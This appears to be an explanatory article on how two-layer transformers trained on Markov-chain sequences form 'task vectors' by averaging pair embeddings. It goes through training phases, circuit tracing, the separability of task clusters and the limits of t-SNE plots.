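# Task vectors in transformers: how an averaged attention output encodes the task behind a sequence

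## The setting: sequences from hidden tasks and a two-layer transformer

A task vector is a vector of activations inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and it carries information about which source generated the sequence the network is reading. Activations are numbers the network computes afresh for every input, while weights are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. A trained transformer can still adapt its predictions to the sequence it has just read, which researchers call in-context learning. To do so, it has to work out which of many sources produced the sequence without changing its weights. A single observation is weak evidence because different sources can produce the same short stretch of data, so the network has to accumulate evidence over the sequence and store the result in a form that later steps of the computation can use.

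This is hard to study in a large language model because nobody has a list of the sources behind the training text. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that task vectors also emerge in small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic data, where the experimenter chooses the sources. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, the most detailed study so far, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) of Princeton University analyze a two-layer transformer that predicts sequences from Markov chains. Each chain counts as one task.

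### Markov chains

A Markov chain is a random process that moves among a fixed set of states, with the next state depending only on the current one. Take two states, A and B. From A the process moves to B with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays put; from B it moves to A with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays. These probabilities make up the chain's transition matrix:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.6\\ 0.2 & 0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

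Columns stand for the current state and rows for the next one, so the entry $T_{\tau\mu}$ is the probability of moving from state $\mu$ to state $\tau$, and every column sums to one.

In the long run, the process spends a fixed share of its time in each state. These shares form the stationary distribution $p$, which satisfies $p = Tp$ because another step of the chain leaves it unchanged. In the example, moves from A to B must be as common as moves from B to A, so $0.2\,p_A = 0.6\,p_B$, which gives $p_A = 0.75$ and $p_B = 0.25$.

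Now take another chain, which moves from A to B with probability 0.3 and from B to A with probability 0.9. Its stationary distribution is also 0.75 and 0.25, so we have to count adjacent pairs, rather than single states, to distinguish it from the original chain. The pair BB makes up 10% of all pairs in the original chain and 2.5% in the new one, or about 25 occurrences against 6 in a sequence of 256 states. Two chains picked at random usually have different stationary distributions, so single-state counts do carry some information about the source, but less than pair counts.

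### Training and test sequences

Gibson and colleagues use $C = 10$ states, so a transition matrix has 100 entries, of which 90 are free because each column must sum to one. Before training, they draw a fixed set of $K$ matrices. They draw each column independently from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions, and choose its parameters so that every possible column is equally likely. $K$ measures the diversity of the training data. They train separate networks at $K = 8, 16, 32$ and so on up to 1,024, and each larger set of matrices contains all the smaller ones.

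To make a training sequence, the program picks one of the $K$ matrices at random, draws a starting state from its stationary distribution and then follows its transition probabilities for up to 256 states. The network receives the states and no label for the chain. At every position it outputs a probability for each possible next state, and training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left\langle \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \hat\pi(s_{n+1}\mid s_1,\dots,s_n)\right\rangle .$$

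Here $\hat\pi$ is the network's predicted probability, $N$ is the sequence length, and the angle brackets stand for an average over sequences. The loss is low when the network gives high probability to the states that come next. Training ran for a million steps of 128 sequences each.

With this many random sequences, the network hardly ever sees the same long one twice, but it can memorise the $K$ matrices. To test whether it has only memorised them, Gibson and colleagues draw new matrices from the same Dirichlet distribution, generate sequences from them and measure the loss again. A network that relies on its stored matrices will do badly on the new sequences.

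### The two-layer transformer

The network first turns each state into a vector of 64 numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running vector at each position to which every later block adds its output. There are two layers, each with an attention layer (Att) followed by a feedforward block (MLP, for multilayer perceptron). Write $x_n^{(0)}$ for the starting vector at position $n$. The stream then develops as follows:

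$$y_n^{(1)} = x_n^{(0)} + \mathrm{Att}^{(1)}\big(x^{(0)}_{\le n}\big), \qquad x_n^{(1)} = y_n^{(1)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(1)}\big(y_n^{(1)}\big)$$

$$y_n^{(2)} = x_n^{(1)} + \mathrm{Att}^{(2)}\big(x^{(1)}_{\le n}\big), \qquad x_n^{(2)} = y_n^{(2)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(2)}\big(y_n^{(2)}\big)$$

A linear map converts the final vector into ten scores, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next state. Each block also rescales its input before using it, but the equations omit this step.

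An attention layer computes a weighted average over positions. At position $n$ it assigns a weight $A_{ni}$ to every position $i$ up to and including $n$. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the output is $\sum_{i\le n} A_{ni} W_V x_i$, where $W_V$ is a learned matrix. The layer computes the weights by comparing a "query" vector from position $n$ with a "key" vector from position $i$, and it also uses the distance between the two positions. At one extreme, nearly all the weight falls on position $n-1$, and the layer copies information about the previous state into the current position. At the other, every position gets the same weight $1/n$, and the layer returns a plain average, an operation known as pooling. An average ignores order, so pooling vectors that each represent a single state gives a result that depends only on how often each state has occurred.

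The feedforward block is a nonlinear network with one hidden layer of 256 units, and it acts on each position separately. Only attention moves information from one position to another. To compute pair frequencies, a network must therefore use one attention layer to copy the previous state to the current position and another to combine the pairs across the sequence. Gibson and colleagues also trained a network with a single layer, and it never learned a strategy based on pairs.

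The two-layer network has about 91,000 weights, going by the paper's equations. At $K = 1{,}024$, the top of the range, the training matrices contain about 92,000 free numbers, so memorising them is demanding for a network of this size.

### Four reference predictors

To identify a trained network's strategy, Gibson and colleagues compare its output with four ideal predictors. All four follow the same Bayesian recipe: start from a prior over transition matrices, update it on the sequence $S_n$ read so far, and average the next-state probabilities over whatever matrices remain plausible,

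$$\hat\pi(\tau\mid\mu) = \int P(T\mid S_n)\,T_{\tau\mu}\,dT .$$

The predictors differ in their prior and in the evidence they use. A memorising predictor's prior covers only the $K$ training matrices. A generalising predictor's prior is the Dirichlet distribution, so it contains information about chains in general but not about any particular chain. Either kind can use single-state frequencies (1-Mem and 1-Gen) or pair frequencies (2-Mem and 2-Gen) as evidence.

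For the generalising predictors the integral reduces to counting:

$$\hat\pi^{\text{1-Gen}}(\tau) = \frac{n_\tau + 1}{n + C}, \qquad \hat\pi^{\text{2-Gen}}(\tau\mid\mu) = \frac{m_{\tau\mu}+1}{n_\mu + C}$$

In 1-Gen, $n_\tau$ is the number of times state $\tau$ has occurred among the $n$ states so far, and the current state plays no role. In 2-Gen, $m_{\tau\mu}$ is the number of moves from the current state $\mu$ to $\tau$, and $n_\mu$ is the number of moves out of $\mu$ to anywhere. The added ones come from the prior and keep an estimate from being zero merely because a state or a move has not turned up yet. (For 1-Gen the prior is an approximation, because there is no known exact formula for how the stationary distributions of such random chains are spread.)

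A memorising predictor weighs the stored matrices $T^{(k)}$ by how well each explains the sequence:

$$\hat\pi^{\text{Mem}}(\tau\mid\mu) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(k\mid S_n)\,T^{(k)}_{\tau\mu}, \qquad P(k\mid S_n) = \frac{L_k}{\sum_j L_j}$$

The quantity $P(k\mid S_n)$ is the posterior over tasks, the probability of each training chain given the sequence so far. The two memorising predictors differ only in the likelihood $L_k$:

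$$L_k^{\text{1-Mem}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p^{(k)}_{s_i}, \qquad L_k^{\text{2-Mem}} = p^{(k)}_{s_1}\prod_{i=2}^{n} T^{(k)}_{s_i s_{i-1}}$$

So 1-Mem does not use order when it computes the posterior over chains, but it then uses the stored transition probabilities for the current state.

A small example shows how much the four can differ. Suppose the training set consists of the two chains described above and the sequence so far is A, A, B, B, A. The true probability that B comes next is 0.2 or 0.3, depending on which chain generated the sequence.

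| Predictor | Calculation | Probability of B next |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | 2 Bs among 5 states: (2+1)/(5+2) | 0.43 |
| 2-Gen | 1 of 2 moves out of A went to B: (1+1)/(2+2) | 0.50 |
| 1-Mem | equal stationary distributions, so posterior 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2-Mem | pair likelihoods give posterior 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.23 |

The memorising predictors do well after five observations because they have only two candidates to choose between. They keep this advantage at full scale, with 128 training chains. Gibson and colleagues find that 2-Mem comes close to its best performance after roughly 100 states and 1-Mem after roughly 1,000, whereas 2-Gen needs about 10,000 states to become comparable to 2-Mem. Picking one chain out of 128 takes seven bits of information, while estimating a matrix from scratch involves 90 numbers. A sequence of 256 states has on average only about 25 moves out of each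 state, spread over ten possible successors. The advantage disappears on an unseen chain because the right matrix is not among the candidates.

### Phases of training

Trained networks behave much like these predictors and switch from one to another during training. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) were the first to map these phases, in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 512 states from between 4 and 2,048 chains, again with ten states, and sorted the results with two tests. First, they shuffled the states of a sequence before giving it to the network. Shuffling keeps the single-state frequencies but destroys the pairs, so performance gets much worse if the network relies on pairs and hardly changes if it relies on single states. Second, they gave the network a sequence from an unseen chain, worked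 out the transition matrix that its predictions implied, and checked whether this matrix was closer to the training matrices, a sign of memorising, or to an equal number of freshly drawn ones.

Together, the tests divide the map of training time against number of chains into four phases, one for each predictor. Park and colleagues reproduced a network's predictions almost perfectly with a weighted mixture of the four predictors. The weights shifted gradually in some places and suddenly in others, so not every border is sharp. A phase is best understood as the region where one predictor has the most weight.

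Gibson and colleagues reproduced the map by measuring how far a network's predictions diverge from those of each predictor, weighting training chains and unseen chains equally. Early in training, networks at nearly every $K$ are closest to 1-Gen. Their later behavior depends on $K$. With few chains, the network passes briefly through 1-Mem and then moves gradually to 2-Mem. With many chains, it stays at 1-Gen for a while and then switches abruptly to 2-Gen. At intermediate $K$, it reaches 2-Gen first and later drifts into 2-Mem, so it can handle unseen chains only temporarily. The labels are least reliable early in training at large $K$, where 1-Gen and 1-Mem both make nearly uniform predictions and a network can resemble both.

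Park and colleagues found that after 839 training steps, networks trained on more than 64 chains predicted unseen chains nearly as well as training chains, while networks trained on few chains did well only on the training chains. With 128 training chains, error on both training and unseen chains fell at around 600 steps. Error on unseen chains then began to rise again, but error on training chains did not.

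Other studies have found parts of this pattern. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, had earlier drawn each sequence's chain from a distribution over chains instead of a fixed list, so there was no fixed set of chains to memorise. Their networks first predicted uniformly, then used single-state frequencies, and then abruptly switched to pair frequencies. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports temporary generalisation at moderate data diversity in several settings, not only Markov chains. Within the Markov-chain setting, Gibson and colleagues varied the architecture and the data in several ways and found all four phases in every case except the single-layer network.

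In the memorising phases, the network has to work out which chain it is reading, and Gibson and colleagues found a pooled vector that encodes which one it is. They call it a "task vector", a term that goes back to *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), where Hendel, Geva and Globerson used it for an activation vector into which a language model compresses the examples in its prompt. They had borrowed the term from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), where it means the difference between a model's weights before and after further training on a task.

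## How averaging over the sequence produces a task vector

The pooled vector that identifies the chain comes from a three-part circuit that Gibson and colleagues call the task recognition head. An encoder turns each pair of neighboring states into a vector, an attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, and a decoder turns the average into a prediction. Gibson and colleagues find this circuit in networks that have reached the 2-Mem phase, in which networks identify the chain from pair frequencies.

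### The pooling circuit step by step

Suppose the network has read the states $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and has to predict $s_{n+1}$. At each position $i$, attention layer 1 puts nearly all its weight on position $i-1$. It adds a transformed copy of the previous state's vector to the residual stream, which then holds

$$y_i^{(1)} \approx x_{s_i} + W_V^{(1)}\,x_{s_{i-1}},$$

where $x_s$ is the starting vector of state $s$. The matrix $W_V^{(1)}$ can turn the copy into directions of the stream that the current state does not occupy. Ten states take up at most ten of the 64 dimensions, so there is room for both, and "A, then B" gives a different sum from "B, then A".

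MLP1 maps this sum to a new vector, the pair embedding $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$, which depends only on the two states. With ten states there are 100 pairs, so $\lambda$ is effectively a lookup table with 100 entries. Gibson and colleagues extracted this table from a trained network by feeding it every possible two-state sequence and recording MLP1's output at the second state. The network uses the same table for every chain, and the chains differ only in how often each entry occurs.

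Attention layer 2 spreads its weight evenly over all positions up to $n$ and returns the average of the pair embeddings. This average is the task vector:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_n}{n}, \qquad \text{where } \lambda_i \text{ stands for } \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$$

(The layer also rescales each embedding and multiplies it by a fixed matrix. Both operations act on one position at a time, so they can count as part of $\lambda$.)

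MLP2 combines the task vector with the current state, and the result determines the prediction:

$$\hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

The function $\psi$ represents all the computation after the averaging. It needs the task vector to determine which transition matrix applies and the current state to determine which column of that matrix to use. The current state reaches MLP2 through MLP1's output at position $n$. This output and the task vector are both in the same residual stream, so they have to share its 64 dimensions.

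### Why the average settles

MLP2's two inputs vary in very different ways. MLP1's output at position $n$ depends only on the last two states, so it jumps from one position to the next, even within a single sequence. The task vector moves slowly. One more state changes it by

$$\varphi_{n+1}-\varphi_n = \frac{\lambda(s_n,s_{n+1})-\varphi_n}{n+1},$$

so after 200 states a new pair moves the average by only about half a percent of the distance between the pair's embedding and the average. Because of this contrast, Gibson and colleagues propose that MLP2 infers the task from the average alone and takes only the current state from MLP1.

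To see where the average settles, collect the 100 pair embeddings as the columns of a matrix $\Lambda$. Let $q^{(k)}$ be the list of pair probabilities of chain $k$, in which the entry for a move from $\mu$ to $\tau$ is $p^{(k)}_\mu T^{(k)}_{\tau\mu}$. If a sequence contains $N$ pairs and the list $m$ counts how often each one occurs, the task vector is $\Lambda m/N$. Gibson and colleagues treat the $N$ pairs as independent draws from $q^{(k)}$, which gives

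$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi\mid k] = \Lambda q^{(k)}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\varphi\mid k) = \frac{1}{N}\,\Lambda\big(\mathrm{diag}(q^{(k)}) - q^{(k)}q^{(k)\top}\big)\Lambda^{\top}.$$

The mean depends on the chain but not on the length of the sequence. The covariance is $1/N$ times that of a single pair embedding, so the typical distance from the mean falls as $1/\sqrt N$, and quadrupling the number of pairs halves it. As the sequence grows, the average therefore approaches a vector determined by the chain rather than by the particular sequence.

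Successive pairs are not independent, because the second state of one pair is the first state of the next. In long sequences from chains like these, the covariance still falls as $1/N$, but its size can differ greatly from the value the formula gives.

### Why the pair embedding must be nonlinear

The circuit needs MLP1 even though the residual stream already holds both states of the pair before MLP1 acts. Two chains, each with states A and B, show why. The "sticky" chain switches state with probability 0.1 at every step, and the "alternating" chain switches with probability 0.9. By symmetry, both chains spend half their time in A and half in B.

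| Chain | AA | AB | BA | BB | Share of A | Average score (+1 repeat, −1 switch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 | +0.8 |
| Alternating | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.8 |

Suppose attention layer 2 averaged a linear embedding of each pair, $Ux_{s_{i-1}} + Vx_{s_i}$, with any matrices $U$ and $V$. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

$$\frac1N\sum_i \big(Ux_{s_{i-1}} + Vx_{s_i}\big) = U\Big(\frac1N\sum_i x_{s_{i-1}}\Big) + V\Big(\frac1N\sum_i x_{s_i}\Big)$$

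Both brackets on the right are averages over single states, and they cover the same states except at the ends of the sequence. The result therefore depends only on how often each state occurred, and it converges to the same vector for both chains.

We can score each pair +1 if the state repeats and −1 if it switches. The average score settles near $0.9-0.1=0.8$ for the sticky chain and near −0.8 for the alternating chain. Here the scores are independent, because the chance of a switch is the same in both states. Each score has variance $1-0.8^2=0.36$, so the average over $N$ pairs has a standard deviation of $0.6/\sqrt N$. After 25 pairs the standard deviation is 0.12, while the two means are 1.6 apart. A guess about the chain is wrong 10% of the time when based on one pair, and less than 1% of the time when based on the majority of five pairs.

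No linear function of the two states can produce this score. If A is +1 and B is −1, such a function has the form $\alpha a+\beta b+\gamma$, where $a$ is the previous state and $b$ is the current state. Its values for AA and BB add up to $2\gamma$, and so do its values for AB and BA, but the scores add up to 2 for the repeats and −2 for the switches. A feedforward block can compute the score, for example as $|a+b|-1$. The absolute value needs only two hidden units, one for positive sums and one for negative sums, and MLP1 has 256.

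When its weights depend only on position, attention layer 1 cannot do this, because its output is linear in the vectors it averages. An induction head doesn't need MLP1 because the weights in its second attention layer depend on the states. This argument omits the rescaling before each block, which is nonlinear and could let some pair information through.

State counts do give one clue to which chain produced the sequence. The sticky chain produces long runs, so its share of A has a standard deviation of about $1.5/\sqrt N$ around one half, compared with about $0.17/\sqrt N$ for the alternating chain. A decoder could guess the chain from how far the share is from one half, and in long sequences it would be right about 89% of the time. Lengthening the sequence further would not raise this accuracy, because both standard deviations shrink at the same rate, but it would keep making the repeat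 score more reliable. The independence assumption predicts a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt N$ for both chains, which is about a third of the sticky chain's value and three times the alternating chain's.

### Why an average can identify a chain

The likelihood that 2-Mem computes for each stored chain is a product over pairs, so its logarithm is a sum over pairs:

$$\log L_k = \log p^{(k)}_{s_1} + \sum_{i=2}^{n}\log T^{(k)}_{s_i s_{i-1}}$$

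Dividing the sum by $n$ turns it into an average over positions, which is what attention layer 2 computes. Suppose the pair embedding had one coordinate for each training chain, with $\log T^{(k)}_{s_i s_{i-1}}$ in coordinate $k$. Coordinate $k$ of the task vector would then be the average log-likelihood under chain $k$. Leaving aside the contribution of the first state, the posterior over tasks would be

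$$P(k\mid S_n) = \frac{e^{\,n\varphi_{n,k}}}{\sum_j e^{\,n\varphi_{n,j}}} .$$

MLP2 would only have to weight the stored probabilities $T^{(k)}_{\tau s_n}$ by this posterior and add them up. For the sticky and alternating chains, a single coordinate is enough. A repeat multiplies the odds of the sticky chain by $0.9/0.1=9$, and a switch divides them by 9. The log-likelihood ratio is therefore $\log 9$ times the sum of the ±1 scores, so for a given number of pairs, the average score determines the posterior.

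This construction shows that an average can be enough, but trained networks don't have to use it. An exact version would not fit into the residual stream for large training sets. The posterior depends only on differences between log-likelihoods, so $K$ random chains generally require $K-1$ coordinates, up to about 90, the number of free values in the pair frequencies of a long sequence. The stream has 64 dimensions, and some of them have to carry the current state. With more than 65 chains, and probably with somewhat fewer, $\lambda$ has to compress the evidence, so the posterior can only be approximate.

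The same encode-average-decode form appears in theoretical work on independent examples. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study a transformer that reads $k$ input-output examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and predicts the output for a new input:

$$M = h\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} g(x_i,y_i),\; x_{k+1}\Big)$$

Here $g$ is the encoder and $h$ the decoder. Averaging the examples evenly suits this problem because reordering them doesn't change the best possible prediction. Wakayama and Suzuki note that order can matter when examples depend on each other, and that a network may then need uneven attention. The order of the states matters in a Markov chain, and attention layer 1 handles this by putting all its weight on one position. Once the states are in pairs, the order of the pairs doesn't affect the likelihood, so attention layer 2 can average them evenly.

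### The missing sequence length

The exponent in the posterior is $n\varphi_{n,k}$, but the average supplies only $\varphi_{n,k}$. For example, an average score of 0.2 can come from three repeats and two switches, which favor the sticky chain by 9 to 1, or from 30 repeats and 20 switches, which favor it by $9^{10}$ (about 3.5 billion) to 1. The next state should repeat with probability 0.82 in the short sequence and 0.90 in the long one. A decoder that receives only the average and the current state cannot produce both probabilities.

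Wakayama and Suzuki derive how quickly confidence should grow with the number of examples. In their setting the hidden variable is the type of task, such as linear or nonlinear regression. Each example adds an increment to the log-likelihood ratio between a wrong type and the true one. They assume that this increment is negative on average, by at least some amount $D$, and that it rarely strays far from its average. The extra squared error from not knowing the type is then at most

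$$5B^2\Big(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,e^{-Dk/2} + (R-1)\,e^{-ck}\Big),$$

where $B$ bounds the size of the outputs, $\alpha$ is the prior probability of the true type, $R$ is the number of types and $c$ is a positive constant that depends on how variable the increments are. Uncertainty about the type thus disappears exponentially fast. For the sticky and alternating chains, the log-likelihood ratio moves by $0.8\times\log 9\approx 1.76$ per pair on average, so the odds against the wrong chain typically grow almost sixfold with every pair.

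Wakayama and Suzuki also trained a 12-layer transformer with ordinary attention on two types of regression. After a few examples, its error came close to that of an ideal predictor that knows the type in advance. With three types, it identified the type more slowly when the data was noisier. In their theoretical model, as in the pooling circuit, the average doesn't record the number of examples. The encoder outputs nonnegative numbers that sum to one, so their average also sums to one however many examples it covers. They write that a mean vector can compress the context without losing information. This can hold only if the decoder also knows the number of examples, because repeating the whole context should increase confidence but leaves the mean unchanged.

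Gibson and colleagues do not explain how their network recovers $n$, and their equation for the prediction does not include it. Other work shows that transformers can infer token positions without an explicit positional signal. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that probes can estimate a token's position from the hidden layers of such models, and conjectures that the models infer position from the number of earlier tokens available to attention. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) gives a construction in which a special start token carries the value 1, all other tokens carry 0, and an attention layer with equal weights returns $1/t$ at position $t$.

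This construction does not carry over directly to the Markov-chain network, which has no start token. At the first position, attention layer 1 can attend only to that position, so MLP1 gets much the same input as it does when a state repeats. The network's position encoding does not provide a count either, because it affects only the attention weights and depends only on the distance between two positions.

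The average itself can serve as a rough substitute for $n$. The sticky chain produces exactly three repeats in five pairs about 7% of the time, but 30 repeats in 50 pairs only about twice in a hundred million sequences. An average of 0.2 is therefore a sign of a short sequence. Training covers every position up to 256, so MLP2 could learn to map in-between averages to moderately confident predictions. Gibson and colleagues did not test whether it does. The lack of an exact $n$ matters most early in a sequence, because later the evidence usually favors one chain so strongly that the exact value makes little difference.

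### Tracing the circuit

Two measures of the attention weights support this account of the attention layers. The previous-state measure is the average weight that a layer puts on the position just before the current one:

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}A_{i,i-1}$$

It equals 1 if the layer attends only to the previous state and is close to zero if the layer spreads its weight evenly over a long sequence. The attention spread measures how many positions the layer effectively uses at the end of the sequence:

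$$e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i\le N}A_{Ni}\log A_{Ni}$$

Gibson and colleagues average $H$ over sequences before taking the exponential. The spread is 256 when the weights are even over 256 positions, and 1 when all the weight is on one position. When networks enter the 2-Mem phase, they show the patterns the pooling circuit requires: in layer 1, the previous-state measure rises sharply and the spread collapses, while in layer 2 the spread stays large.

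Attention weights show where a layer gets its information but not which information later blocks use. Gibson and colleagues investigated this by tracing the connections between blocks. Every block reads the sum of all earlier outputs, so each term of the sum counts as a separate connection. Splitting each attention layer into its queries, its keys and its weighted average gives 23 connections. They ran 512 sequences through a network and recorded the vector on every connection. Then they reran the sequences repeatedly, each time replacing the vector on one connection with its mean over the batch. This removes only the information that differs between sequences. They defined a connection's importance as the resulting change in the network's predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

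In a network trained on 32 chains, the connections with an importance above 0.25 form the pooling circuit. MLP1 receives the current state and the output of attention layer 1. Attention layer 2 then averages MLP1's outputs. MLP2 receives this average and MLP1's output at the current position, and its own output goes to the final linear map. The current state reaches MLP2 mainly through MLP1, since its direct path contributes little.

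Removing one connection at a time can be misleading, because two connections may carry the same information and each can make up for the loss of the other. Testing the whole circuit guards against this. When Gibson and colleagues kept only the connections in the circuit, the divergence stayed reasonably low, and restoring any single connection outside the circuit hardly reduced it. Removing any connection from the circuit increased the divergence. At this level of data diversity, the circuit's connections are therefore all necessary and together close to sufficient.

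The evidence is weaker for networks trained on more chains. At $K=64$ and $K=128$, the traced circuit alone recovers the network's performance poorly. Restoring other connections helps only slightly, and many more of them are needed to recover the performance. Replacing the task vector with one from another sequence still has the expected effect. Gibson and colleagues conclude that the networks keep the encode-average-decode structure but develop additional dependencies between blocks. They link these dependencies to the network passing through the 2-Gen phase first, which they estimate requires about 94 training chains. That explanation fits $K=128$ but not $K=64$. For both networks, the equations for $\varphi_n$ and $\hat\pi_n$ are best read as an approximation that omits some of the routes information takes.

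The tracing method also cannot detect connections that carry only the position, which is relevant to the missing sequence length. Gibson and colleagues compute the mean separately for each position. The vector from such a connection would be the same in every sequence, so replacing it with the mean would change nothing. The method would give the connection an importance of zero even if MLP2 relied on it.

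As a further check, they trained a smaller network with only the essential operations. It gives MLP1 direct access to each pair, replaces attention layer 2 with a plain average and passes the current state to MLP2 separately. With few training chains, this network reaches a lower training loss than 2-Gen but does worse on unseen chains, as expected of a memorising network. The four steps are therefore enough to learn a memorising strategy. However, the main version of the smaller network has two hidden layers in MLP2, so its decoder is more powerful than the original transformer's.

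### A simpler version that pools single states

Networks in the 1-Mem phase also use a pooled vector to identify the chain, but they compute it in the first layer. Attention layer 1 spreads its weight almost evenly over the sequence, and its output is already the task vector:

$$\varphi_n^{\text{single}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_V^{(1)}x_{s_i} = \sum_{\tau}\frac{n_\tau}{n}\,W_V^{(1)}x_\tau$$

This vector encodes the frequency $n_\tau/n$ of each state. MLP1 receives it together with the current state, and MLP1 and MLP2 jointly retrieve the transition probabilities. The network needs no nonlinear step before the average, because the log-likelihood that 1-Mem uses is already linear in the state counts:

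$$\log L_k^{\text{1-Mem}} = \sum_\tau n_\tau\log p^{(k)}_\tau$$

There is also enough space, since the frequencies of ten states contain only nine free numbers. However, 1-Mem uses only these frequencies as evidence, and the sticky and alternating chains have the same stationary distribution, so it gives each chain a probability of one half however long the sequence is.

Networks in the 1-Gen phase compute the same average of single states, but MLP1 turns it directly into a prediction, and the current state has practically no influence. A network can therefore move from 1-Gen to 1-Mem without changing what it averages. The later blocks only have to start combining the average with the current state and stored transition probabilities.

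## Testing whether the vectors of different tasks are separable

The pooling circuit works only if MLP2 can distinguish the task vectors of different chains. Sequences from chain $k$ produce a cloud of task vectors around the mean $\Lambda q^{(k)}$. Two chains are separable when the distance between their means is large relative to the width of their clouds. The distance alone is not enough to judge separability, because multiplying every pair embedding by ten moves the means ten times further apart and also makes the clouds ten times wider, so the best possible decoder would confuse the chains just as often.

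### Distance between tasks and spread within a task

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, express this comparison as a ratio. For tasks $j$ and $k$ it is

$$R_{jk} = \frac{v_j + v_k}{2\,\lVert \bar\varphi^{(j)} - \bar\varphi^{(k)}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar\varphi^{(k)}$ is the mean task vector of task $k$ and $v_k$ is the average squared distance of that task's vectors from the mean. They add up the ratio over all pairs of tasks and treat a total below 1 as a sign that the tasks remain distinguishable. In a pretrained language model, they found that the variance within a task fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples in the prompt. The formula for the covariance of $\varphi$ predicts the same $1/N$ law for the Markov-chain network.

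The network needs more pairs when the chains are more similar. The average repeat scores of the sticky and alternating chains are 1.6 apart, with a spread of $0.6/\sqrt N$. For two milder chains that switch state with probabilities 0.45 and 0.55, the average scores are only 0.2 apart, with a spread of about $1/\sqrt N$.

| Pairs read | Sticky and alternating: gap in standard deviations | Milder chains: gap in standard deviations | Milder chains: wrong guesses |
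|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13 | 1.0 | 31% |
| 100 | 27 | 2.0 | 16% |
| 256 | 43 | 3.2 | 5% |

The gap measured in standard deviations grows as $\sqrt N$, so a long enough sequence separates any two chains with different mean task vectors. Similar chains may still overlap after 256 states.

A value of $R$ near the threshold of 1 can go with poor or nearly perfect separation, because $R$ counts spread in every direction, while only spread along the line between two means causes confusion. In one dimension, $R=1$ means that the means are one standard deviation apart, and a decoder guesses wrong 31% of the time. In 32 dimensions with equal spread in each, $R=1$ means that they are $\sqrt{32}\approx5.7$ standard deviations apart, and the error is about 0.2%.

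Adding tasks to the same space brings the nearest means closer together. For example, nine chains with switching probabilities 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 have average scores from −0.8 to 0.8, spaced 0.2 apart. Separating the middle chain from its neighbors by four standard deviations takes about 400 pairs, while separating the two extreme chains from each other takes only three. On a line, doubling the number of tasks halves the spacing and so quadruples the sequence length needed. If the means of $K$ tasks evenly fill a $D$-dimensional region, the spacing shrinks only as $K^{-1/D}$, so doubling the number of tasks raises the required length by about 17% in nine dimensions and 4% in 32.

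The ideal predictors are consistent with this. Gibson and colleagues find that, at a fixed sequence length, 1-Mem gets worse as $K$ grows, while 2-Mem stays comparatively stable. 1-Mem uses evidence with only nine dimensions, compared with about 90 for 2-Mem. A trained network falls somewhere in between because its stream has 64 dimensions.

### Projecting the task vectors onto a plane

To see whether the clouds separate during training, Gibson and colleagues ran many sequences through the network and recorded the output of attention layer 2 at the last position. This is a sensible place to look because the network has not yet combined the task with the current state. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) points out that later in the network, the hidden state depends on both even with a very long context, so vectors from a single task would not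 converge to one point.

They then projected the vectors onto a plane with t-SNE, a method for mapping high-dimensional data that van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). In the network trained on 64 chains, the map shows diffuse clouds early in training and a well-separated cluster for each task later. Gibson and colleagues observed such clusters for up to 128 chains.

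The method tries to keep neighbors together. For each point $i$, it converts the distances $d_{ij}$ to the other points into probabilities:

$$p_{j\mid i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{l\neq i} e^{-d_{il}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

The algorithm chooses the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbors, called the perplexity, which the user sets. It then averages $p_{j\mid i}$ and $p_{i\mid j}$, computes a corresponding set of probabilities from distances on the plane, and moves the points to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets.

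This procedure discards the quantity that defines separability. Adding a constant $c$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor $e^{-c/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels, so the map stays the same. For example, if points within a cluster are at distance 1 from each other and points in different clusters are at distance 3, adding 100 to the squared distances changes these distances to 10.05 and 10.44. The clusters are then barely separated, but t-SNE still produces the same map.

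Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that a perfectly clustered map can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. They measure cluster strength with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster, $a$, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, $b$:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

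In the example, the score drops from 0.67 to 0.04. The distances between clusters on the map are no more reliable. According to the literature review *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), analysts commonly interpret such distances even when the projection does not preserve them.

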